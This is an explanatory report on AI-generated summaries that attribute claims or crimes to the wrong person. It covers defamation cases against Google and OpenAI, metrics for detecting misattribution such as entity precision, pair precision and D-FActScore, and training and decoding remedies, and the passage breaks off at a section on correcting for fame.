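In Germany, Google's AI Overviews attributed the conduct of some companies to others, an error that resembles namesake merging. When people searched for a Munich publishing house or its subsidiary together with words such as "scam", the overviews described the two firms as known for dubious business practices and linked them to subscription traps. The information was about other companies that had no connection with the publishers, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

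The publishers demanded that Google stop, and took it to court when its response did not satisfy them. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court (case 26 O 869/26) granted most of what they wanted in a preliminary injunction, a provisional order that forbids Google to repeat the false statements. Google had already stopped displaying the exact texts. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty attached, and nothing prevented its software from generating the same claims again. The court also declined to limit the order to Germany, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

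Full proceedings could still reverse the order. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quoted Google's 11 June response that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. A day later, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. No appeal decision appears to be public.

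At the end of October, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Vetrugno lists four related decisions, including the Munich one, but they rest on different areas of law.

| German court | Date | Area of law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt Regional Court | 10 September 2025 | Competition | Accepted in principle that a company can be liable |
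| Hamburg Regional Court | 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Applied these rights to a chatbot's invented statement |
| Hamm Higher Regional Court | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Found a comparable duty and allowed an appeal |
| Munich I Regional Court | 28 May 2026 | Personality rights | Ordered Google to stop repeating the statements |

The Frankfurt case may be the one The Next Web mentions, in which a surgeon lost but the court accepted that Google can be liable for an overview. The Hamm decision could have the widest effect because the appeal goes to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

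Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google for defamation over an AI Overview, and the case ended without a ruling. According to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), he objected to false statements that courts had convicted him of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child, and assault causing bodily harm. The overview also allegedly included a statement that he was on the national sex offender registry.

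Ashley MacIsaac filed a defamation claim against Google in Ontario in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million, but withdrew it on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). No court decided whether Google was liable, so the withdrawal does not show that Google was in the right.

In a similar case still open in Illinois, James Keene alleges that AI Overviews in 2025 and 2026 described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*. In that story, he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession, so the model may have attributed the other man's crimes to Keene.

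One of the overviews credited its claim to Wikipedia. Keene alleges in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If he is right, the overview contained a false credit as well as a false accusation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

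### Whose statement is it?

In Munich, Google argued that an overview is not Google's own statement. On this view, a search engine automatically displays what others have published, so Google should be liable only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. German courts have long applied roughly this rule to ordinary search results, because a search engine could hardly function if it had to check every page in advance.

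The court found that an overview does more than display search results. This one answered the question in Google's own words, first stating that there were signs of a scam, then listing the supposed warning signs and advising users what to do. The top search result, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with the companies in question.

The court held Google directly responsible because the company had chosen to offer overviews and alone could influence their output. The court considered checks feasible, at least by comparing an overview with the pages behind it. It also saw no need to extend the protection for search results to overviews, because people can use a search engine without them.

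The court also reasoned that the publishers had no grounds to sue the websites behind the overview, because those websites had not made the false statements. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had no effective claim against anyone. The same reasoning applies to many misattributions.

### Whether links and warnings are enough

Google also argued that users can check the links and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was understandable on its own and contained nothing to suggest it was unreliable. The court compared overviews to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher can be liable even if readers never open the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable.

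The evidence about readers mostly supports the court. Few readers click the links, and some do not realise they are reading an AI summary. Even a diligent reader may be unable to confirm an answer. The Decoder cites an analysis of Gemini 3 overviews by the AI startup Oumi for the New York Times, in which the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. In the Munich case, a reader who opened the top result would have had to read it closely to notice that its warning was about someone else.

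However, if the ruling makes Google liable before anyone reports an error, Google has to prevent errors it does not know about. As TCI Law points out, a fairly safe way to do this would be to say nothing negative about any person or company. Someone who received a suspicious email could then no longer ask Google whether it was a known fraud.

TCI Law suggests a prominent warning at the top of each overview as a first step. Google's current notice says in small grey type at the end that AI responses may include mistakes. TCI Law doubts that such a notice would be enough to restore the rule that Google is liable only after a complaint. In the memory experiment, participants who knew that AI had written the text were misled just as often, which is another reason for caution, though knowing who wrote a text is different from being warned that it may be wrong.

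Warnings mattered much more in Georgia. Judge Cason's first reason for ruling against Walters was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI repeatedly warned users about errors. ChatGPT also told Riehl that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation filed its complaint, according to AEI, a US think tank. Riehl soon realised that the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he later admitted he had not believed it.

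The judge's other main reason was that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, reports that the judge accepted all its arguments. These included the claims that Walters could not recover any damages and that OpenAI had not even been negligent, because it worked hard to reduce such errors and warn users about them.

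In a court filing, OpenAI (2023) blamed Riehl for deliberately misusing ChatGPT and spreading a claim he knew to be untrue. Walters objected to the idea that a company could avoid liability by adding enough disclaimers. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each rumour by admitting it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

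Walters's objection has some merit. Readers of a general warning learn that some statements are wrong but not which ones, and someone who knew nothing about the lawsuit could easily have believed the accusation. But the ruling also depended on the fact that Riehl had other reasons to doubt the summary and did not believe it. The company would find it much harder to use this defense if an employer had read a similar summary and withdrawn a job offer.

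The rulings in Georgia and Munich do not directly contradict each other, because the courts answered different questions. Walters wanted compensation for a past statement, and the judge considered how one journalist would have understood it. The publishers wanted Google to stop making certain statements to anyone who searched for them. They did not have to show that Google knew the statements were false, because the court treated the company as directly responsible.

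Keene's case may be a closer American comparison with Munich, since it also concerns text that Google shows to people who were only searching the web. He alleges that the false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to argue that it did not know about the problem. OpenAI could make that argument more easily against Walters, because its filing stated that it had known nothing about him or about ChatGPT's answers to Riehl.

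## Tests that detect a wrong attribution

Software can easily detect a name that appears nowhere in the source by comparing the names in the summary with those in the source. A swap between Holt and Ruiz is harder to detect, because both names belong in the summary and only what is attributed to each is wrong.

### Counting names

Nan and colleagues proposed a simple test in 2021. *Entity precision* is the share of names in a summary that also occur in the source text:

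entity precision = *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) / *N*(*h*),

where *N*(*h*) is the number of names in the summary and *N*(*h* ∩ *s*) is the number of those with a match in the source.

Both attributions in the summary "Holt proposed the cut, and Ruiz opposed it" are wrong. The summary still scores 2 out of 2 on a test that checks only whether its names appear in the source, because the transcript of the council meeting contains both.

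The matching rule also accepts some names that are absent from the source. A name counts as a match if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. This allows "Barack Obama" to match an article that says only "Obama", but "Carlos Ruiz" would also match a transcript that mentions only Ana Ruiz, and "Harvard University" would match an article about some other university. Nan and colleagues checked ten reference summaries by hand and found no wrong matches, but ten are too few to show that such cases are rare. The rule can also reject a correct name, such as Holt's when the transcript calls her only "Madam Mayor".

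Even older systems came close to perfect entity precision on some texts. BART, a summariser from 2019, scored 99.4% on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and 99.9% after the researchers removed faulty training examples. Entity precision is still an easy way to find names that need checking, but it can hardly distinguish good summarisers from better ones.

A companion score, recall against the reference summary, measures what share of the reference's names the new summary keeps. If the reference is "Ruiz proposed the cut, and Holt opposed it", the summary "Holt opposed the cut" has perfect entity precision but a recall of 1 out of 2, because it leaves out Ruiz. However, this test requires someone to write a reference summary, and nobody does that for an ordinary meeting.

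### Checking who did what

To detect a swap, a test has to compare links. The council transcript supports two pairs: Ruiz and "proposed the cut", and Holt and "opposed the cut". The faulty summary pairs Holt with the proposal and Ruiz with the opposition. If *P*(*h*) is the set of pairs in the summary and *P*(*s*) the set in the source,

pair precision = |*P*(*h*) ∩ *P*(*s*)| / |*P*(*h*)|.

The summary scores 0 out of 2. The table applies both tests to the eight faulty summaries of the *Gazette*'s account of the meeting.

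| Kind of error | Does entity precision detect it? | Does pair precision detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name absent from the source | Yes | Yes |
| Swap between two names | No | Yes |
| Reversed roles | No | Yes, if the pairs record who did what to whom |
| Swapped speaker | No | Yes |
| Namesake merging | No | Yes, unless the source also covers the namesake |
| Wrong publication | Yes, unless the source also names the *Herald* | Yes, if the pairs include publications |
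| Omitted attribution | No | No |
| Claim restated as fact | No | No |

The last two errors go undetected because they remove a pair instead of creating a false one. Counting how many of the source's pairs appear in the summary would reveal the loss, but every summary leaves out most of its source, so someone would have to decide which pairs matter.

Extracting the pairs is the difficult part. Nan and colleagues judged in 2021 that software for finding such relations was not yet accurate enough for practical use. A language model can now do the extraction, but it can misread the transcript just as a summariser can. If the same model writes the summary and extracts the pairs, it may connect "her proposal" to Holt both times. The false pair in the summary will then match a false pair from the source, and the test will miss the error.

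For statements, each pair consists of a speaker and what that person said. Software can search the transcript for the turn that best matches a statement in the summary, then compare the speaker's label with the name in the summary. This works well for exact quotations but less reliably for paraphrases, especially if several people made similar points. It can also confuse a speaker with someone whose opinion she reports. If Webb tells a colleague, "Holt thinks the library will close", the turn is labeled with Webb's name even though the opinion is Holt's.

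### Finding the passage behind a claim

A test can also start with one claim and look for its source. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets readers check part of a sentence. The reader highlights some words, such as "she proposed the cut". A model rewrites them as a sentence that makes sense alone, using the rest of the summary to replace "she" with a name, and then searches the source for short passages that support it. If "she" refers to Holt in the summary but the only passage about a proposal names Ruiz, the claim has no support.

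The method greatly reduces how much the reader has to check. In summaries of several news articles, the text behind a claim shrank from about 1,700 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But the short passages often left out something essential. The researchers checked 20 examples of each kind themselves:

| Type of text | Claims that the full sources supported | Claims that the short passages supported |
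|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 91.5% | 39.0% |
| Long answers to questions | 90.9% | 59.5% |

On these figures, a checker that read only the short passages would reject more than half of the sound claims in the news summaries. The passages often lacked the wider subject. In one case they covered the issues raised at a confirmation hearing but not the Supreme Court. Names are likely to cause the same problem, because a passage such as "I move that we cut the library budget" supports a claim about Ruiz only if it includes her speaker label.

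*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment that compared two ways of finding the source passages behind a summary sentence. One used a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. The other converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and chose the source sentences whose lists were most similar to the summary sentence's. Three analysts reviewed the results for 30 summary sentences and preferred the passages found by similarity.

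A similarity search is useful for finding the source passage behind a summary's claim, but a close match is poor evidence that the name is right. "Holt proposed the cut" and "Ruiz proposed the cut" differ by one word, so the search would probably find the same passage for both. A second step has to compare the name in the summary with the name in the passage.

### Swapping names in the source

In a swap test, researchers change a name throughout a text, have a model summarise both versions, and check whether the name in the summary changes too. They know which name is correct because they put it in the source themselves.

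Song and colleagues scored finished summaries with

*f*(original article, its summary) − *f*(altered article, its summary),

where *f* is an automatic measure of how well a summary agrees with its article. A score of zero means that the model summarises the altered article as faithfully as the original.

A model can improve on ordinary articles without improving on this test. For PEGASUS trained on XSum, a different method of choosing words raised agreement with the original articles from 32.9 to 34.1 points, but the loss after a swap barely changed (1.76 points compared with 1.79). Good results on ordinary articles are therefore weak evidence that a summariser will follow a source that gives an unexpected name.

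The swap has to change every mention of a person. *Bias in News Summarization* describes software that groups all the mentions of each person, then changes full names, first names, surnames, titles and pronouns to match. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a collection of altered passages for question answering, leaves updating pronouns and abbreviations to future work. If a swap changed "Ana Ruiz" but left "A.R." in the minutes, the text would contradict itself, and a wrong name in the summary would reveal little about the model.

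Researchers can measure prominence drift by counting the wrong replacements in each direction. Suppose they write 1,000 pairs of transcripts about a little-known person and a prominent one, swapping the two names within each pair. In the invented results below, Ruiz stands for the little-known people and Holt for the prominent ones.

| Person credited in the summary | Ruiz made the proposal | Holt made the proposal |
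|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 940 | 10 |
| Holt | 35 | 965 |
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Someone else | 5 | 5 |

The prominent name wrongly replaces the obscure one 35 times, and the reverse happens ten times. The drift is (35 − 10) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points. Without drift, each of the 45 errors would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 tests.

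Accurate models need large tests because they make few errors. A split of seven errors to one could be due to chance, which produces a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. If a model misattributes 1% of proposals, researchers need about 400 pairs of transcripts to collect eight errors. They also need many different names, because a test with one mayor might measure something peculiar to her name.

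Inaccurate summaries can still have a low drift score. If faulty speaker labels cause 50 errors in each direction, the difference is zero, although 100 of the 2,000 summaries credit the wrong person.

### True claims about different people

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies namesake merging using 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, Chiang and Lee gave a model five short Wikipedia passages, some about different people with that name, and asked for a biography.

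The model Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the year of death is that of another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, but no Dick Hanley fits both.

Chiang and Lee started from FActScore, a measure that splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that a reference source supports. It gives the two Hanley claims 2 out of 2. Their corrected version, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, and then checks each group against the page of the one person who fits it best:

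D-FActScore = (1/|*A*|) × Σᵢ (number of facts in *A*ᵢ that *C*ᵢ supports),

where *A* is the set of all facts in the text, *A*ᵢ is the group about the *i*th apparent person, and *C*ᵢ is that person's page. Whichever Hanley the test picks, his page supports only one of the two claims, so the score is 1 out of 2.

Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

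| Model, all from 2023 | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per text. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, whereas Llama combined them into one. The correction also changed the ranking, with Llama scoring higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore.

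An automatic evaluation that used GPT-3.5 instead of human annotators ranked the models by D-FActScore in the same order but missed many of the mixtures. For Llama, the gap between the two measures was 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 in the human evaluation.

Chiang and Lee also checked whether fame influenced the choice of subject. When the passages covered several people but the biography described only one, the models chose the person with the most page views in 45% to 55% of cases. A random choice between two people would give 50%, so these results show little sign that models favour the famous namesake.

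More recent models can often tell namesakes apart when they have enough context. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini to build a database of facts with separate entries, each with a short description, for Munich the city and *Munich* the film. They examined 100 cases in which the system had matched a name to an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were correct. But many of those cases were probably easy because the name had only one common meaning, and the models were sorting entries rather than writing summaries.

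D-FActScore works best when every person has their own page, but Ana Ruiz, the deputy treasurer, may appear only in council minutes and a few news stories. Before running the test, someone would have to work out which of those documents are about her and which are about the chess champion.

### Rewriting a claim to identify one person

A claim such as "she won a medal in 1986" is impossible to check without knowing who "she" is, and adding a name may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that credits her with a namesake's medal at the European Athletics Championships. A checker given only "Ann Jansson won a medal" can find support for it on the wrong woman's page.

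Too much detail creates the opposite problem. If the claim becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957, won a medal", a checker may reject it only because a document does not give her date of birth.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim a *molecular fact* if it identifies its subject clearly and adds as little as possible. Among all the rewritten versions *m* that identify the right person, the best one is

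argmax |*E*(*m*)|,

where *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than the version with the date of birth because more documents can confirm it. For the council meeting, "Ana Ruiz, the deputy treasurer, proposed the cut" would probably be enough.

They had GPT-4 Turbo write such claims in two steps. It first decided whether the name was ambiguous and what kind of detail would settle it, such as a profession or birth year. It then added that detail. They compared this method with three others on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A smaller model checked each claim, and the check counted as correct only if the verdict matched the human one and relied on the right person's page.

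| Form of the claim | All claims checked correctly | Unsupported claims checked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original short fact | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple instruction | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with SAFE, an earlier method | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Molecular facts worked best on the unsupported claims, which matter most for finding misattributions, but the checker still got more than 60% of them wrong. The simple instruction had slightly better overall accuracy because most claims were supported. In a sample of 25 claims, the researchers found unnecessary detail in 56% of the simple instruction's versions, compared with 24% of the molecular facts.

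The rewriting can also hide an error. Suppose a summary says, "Holt addressed the council. She proposed the cut." A reader will think "she" is Holt. If the rewriting model is given the transcript and changes the claim to "Ruiz proposed the cut", the checker will approve it and the misleading summary will pass. The model should replace "she" with the name a reader would infer from the summary alone.

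### How well models judge summaries

Developers can ask another language model to look for mistakes instead of designing a separate test for each error. Ramnath and colleagues tested four such judges on the 192 conversation summaries that their annotators had checked. They gave each judge a definition and examples of one type of error at a time, and asked whether each sentence contained that error.

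The results are balanced accuracies. Each is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Swapped speaker | Wrong linking | Claim restated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

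The first three judges detected swapped speakers about equally well. At most 46 summaries contained that error, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 was clearly better at detecting when a summary presented someone's claim as fact.

A judge with 71% accuracy is not reliable enough to work alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries swap a speaker, and the judge is equally accurate on faulty and sound summaries. It would flag 71 of the faulty summaries and miss 29. It would also flag 261 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one in five warnings would be correct.

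Researchers often test judges on errors they have planted, because they then know exactly what is wrong. *CLIFF* (2021) describes a simple way to plant an error by replacing a name in a correct summary with another of the same type from the source. In one example, the replacement changes a sick owl's location from Flintshire to Bettisfield.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of planted errors in statements about news and encyclopedia articles. Its coreference errors include swapped pronouns and merged sentences that credit one person with another's act. The judges had to notice the error and name its type.

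| Checker | Entity errors identified | Coreference errors identified | Correct statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| o3 | 61.9% | 43.8% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 76.2% | 9.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama model trained by Bai and colleagues | 90.5% | 95.3% | 89.3% |

The percentages imply that the test contained only 21 entity errors and 64 coreference errors, so small differences mean little. A judge that noticed an error but gave it the wrong label got no credit. Even so, GPT-5 reported errors in more than half of the correct statements, so following up its warnings would be tedious.

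The specially trained model had a large lead partly because it had learned from errors planted in the same way. On FRANK, the collection of real errors by older summarisers, a second trained version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5% at separating sound from faulty text. A checker that does well on planted swaps may therefore be no better at finding summarisers' real mistakes.

*LongNovel* (2026) tests some newer judges on much longer texts, using 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English novels. Half of the summaries contain errors, including wrong entities and wrong relations, some planted and some written by models. For passages of about 100,000 tokens, roughly eight hours of speech, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. DeepSeek did at least as well on these passages as on shorter ones, so a longer source does not necessarily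 make a judge less accurate. But the scores at this length come from only 100 summaries and combine all types of error, so they do not show how often the newer judges would notice that a summary had swapped Holt and Ruiz.

### Mistakes that begin in the source

If the council's clerk swapped the two names in the transcript, a summary that repeated the mistake would score perfectly on both names and pairs. A passage search would return the clerk's sentence as support, and a model judge given only the transcript would have no basis for marking the summary wrong. D-FActScore has the same weakness if the error is on the Wikipedia page.

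Detecting a wrong attribution requires a second record. For a meeting, that could be the audio, but models have had difficulty using it. *M3-SLU* (2025) uses long conversations with several speakers to test models that accept audio directly, and reports that models at the time could not reliably work out who said what.

Minutes taken by hand could also reveal the error, if the person who wrote them did not copy the names from the transcript. Where the minutes and the transcript disagree, the reader can play that part of the recording to check which is right.

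## Ways to reduce misattribution

Developers can reduce misattribution when they train a model, while it writes, and in the software around it. Platforms can also change how they publish the summaries. A remedy that checks only names can stop a model from adding Colin Marsh, who was never mentioned, to a summary of the council meeting, but not from swapping Holt and Ruiz.

| Stage | Remedy | Evidence so far |
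|---|---|---|
| Training | Remove examples with unsupported names | Tested on news summaries |
| Training | Reward accurate names | Tested on meeting summaries, without average results |
| Training | Weaken associations with names | Tested on altered biographies |
| Writing | Choose among candidate summaries | Tested on news summaries |
| Writing | Amplify an overlooked word (CoDA) | Tested on short prompts and questions |
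| Writing | Correct for fame (PopDebias) | Tested on multiple-choice questions |
| Pipeline | Correct speaker labels during a meeting | Tested on recordings with simulated participants |
| Pipeline | Select material before writing | Tested with names in place of quotations |
| Pipeline | Attach a passage to each sentence | First step tested on answers to questions |
| Pipeline | Withhold unclear names | Tested indirectly on news summaries |
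| Platform | Show the original text, or switch summaries off | In use, but without published measurements of the effect |
| Platform | Let authors edit, or send corrections to copies | Proposed |

Most of these tests used models that predate today's chatbots or were small even when they were new, so current models may gain less.

### Cleaner training examples

Nan and colleagues removed unsupported names from the reference summaries that a model learns to imitate. Their software looks for each name in the source text and deletes any sentence with a name it can't find. If no sentence is left, it drops the example. XSum's reference summaries have only one sentence each, so the filter removed about a third of its training examples, compared with only about 300 of the 287,000 examples from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

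The filter raised the share of names that matched the source in BART's XSum summaries to 98.2%. The share of names from the reference summaries that BART included fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%. The summaries' score on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, also fell slightly, from 45.6 to 45.4 out of 100. In a variant where BART listed the important names before writing the summary, 99.0% of names matched the source, but the ROUGE-1 score dropped to 43.4.

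A filter that removes names missing from the source article also removes correct ones, and it keeps examples that swap two names from the article. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a more selective method, in which a classifier labels each name in the training set and training penalises the summariser only for names the classifier considers false. Correct names missing from the article can therefore remain, but any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the training.

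### Rewards for accurate names

Another approach is to let a model write summaries, score their names, and adjust the model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, used this score:

EHI = (*e*^PH + *e*^EF) / (*e*^PH + *e*^EF + *e*^NH + *e*^OF + *e*^LF).

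*CHI* (2026) defines the five parts by comparing the sets of names in the source, the reference summary and the new summary. PH measures the overlap between the new summary and the reference, and EF measures the overlap among all three texts. The other three parts lower the score. NH is the share of names in the new summary that appear in neither the source nor the reference, OF is the overlap between the new summary and the source, and LF is meant to penalise lost names.

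If the source and the reference both name Holt and Ruiz, a correct summary with both names scores 0.50 under these definitions, and so does one that swaps them. If Colin Marsh replaces Ruiz, the score drops to 0.42. The reward can therefore discourage invented names, but it does not penalize swaps.

The formula has other problems. OF penalizes a model for using names from the source. Katwe and colleagues state that the index equals 1 when all three penalties are zero, but each zero penalty still adds *e*⁰ = 1 to the denominator, so the index can't exceed 0.64. With the 2026 definitions, it also can't fall below about 0.20, yet one of their published examples scores 0.12. They may have calculated the parts differently in 2025.

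Researchers trained Flan-T5 Large, Google's 2022 model, on meeting transcripts. Index scores ranged from 0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards, but the paper gives no averages. The names in the summaries also matched those in the reference summaries better after training. However, among the trained model's summaries, those with higher index scores tended to match the reference names less well, which suggests that the index may be a poor reward for improving names.

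The team also entered four small models in a 2025 competition for automatic meeting minutes. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) report that the team's minutes of project meetings scored 1.0 to 1.1 out of 5 for covering the main topics, compared with 3.7 for GPT-4's. Nobody entered the same models without the reward, so these scores don't show that it failed. The scores also came from GPT-4, and its ratings agreed poorly with people's.

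The meetings were a poor test of name handling in any case, because the organisers had replaced the names of people and organisations with codes such as PERSON14 to protect the participants.

### Training against associations with names

In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) tried to stop summarisers from guessing a person's nationality from their name. They used biographies in which Ladhak and colleagues had replaced the person's name, so that the text states one nationality and the name suggests another.

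The method works on models that first convert an article into numbers and then write a summary from them. During training, software calculates which small change to the numbers would make the reference summary hardest to produce. It applies that change and trains the model to produce the reference summary anyway:

*e*′ = *e* + ε × sgn(∂*L*/∂*e*).

Here *e* stands for the article's numbers, *L* for the model's error and ε for the size of the change. The sign function sgn gives the direction each number has to move to increase the error. A model that writes the right summary despite such changes should depend less on a single cue, such as a Vietnamese name.

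| Model | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | ROUGE-1 on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61% | 13.41% | 43.45 |
| BART, with paraphrased articles added to training | 3.96% | 8.69% | 41.91 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.76% | 4.42% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.76% | 2.39% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.72% | 2.33% | 37.86 |

AdvSumm removed more than two-thirds of BART's errors but lowered its ROUGE score by 3.4 points. Switching from BART to Flan-T5 removed even more errors. Adding AdvSumm to Flan-T5 then had almost no further effect on errors and lowered ROUGE by about two points. AdvSumm can also leave other invented details in place. A model trained with it wrote that a gunman at a Texas church had wounded three people, which was not in the source.

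Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt the method to most current chatbots, which have no separate component for reading the article. They also tested whether a model gives the right person a wrong attribute, not whether it credits an act to the wrong person. Longpre and colleagues come closer to that problem by training on altered passages, where the model has to write an unexpected name when the source gives one.

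### Choosing among several summaries

A developer who can't retrain a model can have it write several summaries and pick the one least likely to contain errors. Akani and colleagues used BART to generate 77 summaries of each article. They kept those with the smallest share of names absent from the source, then chose the one to which BART assigned the highest probability.

On XSum, the average share of absent names fell from 27.7% with BART's usual method to 6.9%. The share of summaries with at least one such name fell from 52.5% to 21.5%. ROUGE-1 also fell, from 45.3 to 40.2, but almost all of this loss came from the way the researchers generated the 77 candidate summaries. When they picked the most probable candidate without checking names, ROUGE-1 was 40.3. A better way of generating candidates might therefore avoid most of the loss.

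Two people also checked the names and quantities in summaries of ten XSum articles. They judged 62% of them correct in the chosen summaries and 49% in BART's usual ones. Ten articles are too few for a precise estimate, but even the chosen summaries still had many errors.

This method multiplies the computation needed for writing, and it works only if at least one candidate is good. It catches swaps only if the software also checks who did what in each candidate.

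### Amplifying an overlooked word

Zhang and colleagues designed CoDA to counter overshadowing. Asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a model may answer "Yoshua Bengio", as if the word "African" were missing. CoDA looks for the overlooked word and increases its influence, without any further training:

1. Mask a word in the prompt, such as "African". Calculate the probability of every possible next token with the full prompt *X* and with the masked prompt *X*′.
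2. For each prompt, keep only tokens that are at least 1% as probable as the most probable one.
3. For each token *y* that remains in both lists, calculate log [*p*(*y* | *X*) / *p*(*y* | *X*′)]. A negative result means that the token is more probable without the masked word.
4. Find any "escaping" tokens, which remain only with the full prompt. Each receives log *p*(*y* | *X*) minus the log of the lowest masked probability among the tokens with a negative result.
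5. Add the negative results to the escaping tokens' scores. If the total is positive, CoDA treats the masked word as overshadowed. If not, it tries another word.
6. Once it has found an overshadowed word, choose the token with the highest score from steps 3 and 4.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and each name counts as one token:

| Candidate | Full prompt | "African" masked | Score |
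|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 60% | 80% | log (0.60 / 0.80) = −0.29 |
| Yann LeCun | 5% | 10% | log (0.05 / 0.10) = −0.69 |
| A less famous African researcher | 30% | 0.5% | log (0.30 / 0.10) = +1.10 |

The total is +0.12, so "African" counts as overshadowed. The model would normally write "Yoshua Bengio", the most probable name, but CoDA chooses the African researcher, whose probability depends most on the masked word.

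The paper's headline gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 are percentage points, not relative increases. They are measured against the share of exactly correct answers when the model always picks the most probable token.

| Test | Model | Usual method | CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow: artificial associations | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap: end a proverb with a specified new word | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
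| NQ-Swap: answer from a passage with a replaced name | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

Each figure is the largest gain on its test, and both models date from 2023. One part of MemoTrap improved by only 5.5 points. NQ-Swap is the closest test to summarising, because the model has to follow a text that contradicts its memory. Even with CoDA, Llama 2 got nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score by 10.7 points, more than half of CoDA's gain.

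Zhang and colleagues did not test CoDA on summaries. A council transcript contains thousands of words that might be overshadowed, and the model has to run another calculation for each word the software masks. CoDA could help if the model overlooks "deputy" in "deputy mayor", but it has no obvious way to correct a wrong speaker label, because the error is in the label itself.

### Correcting for fame

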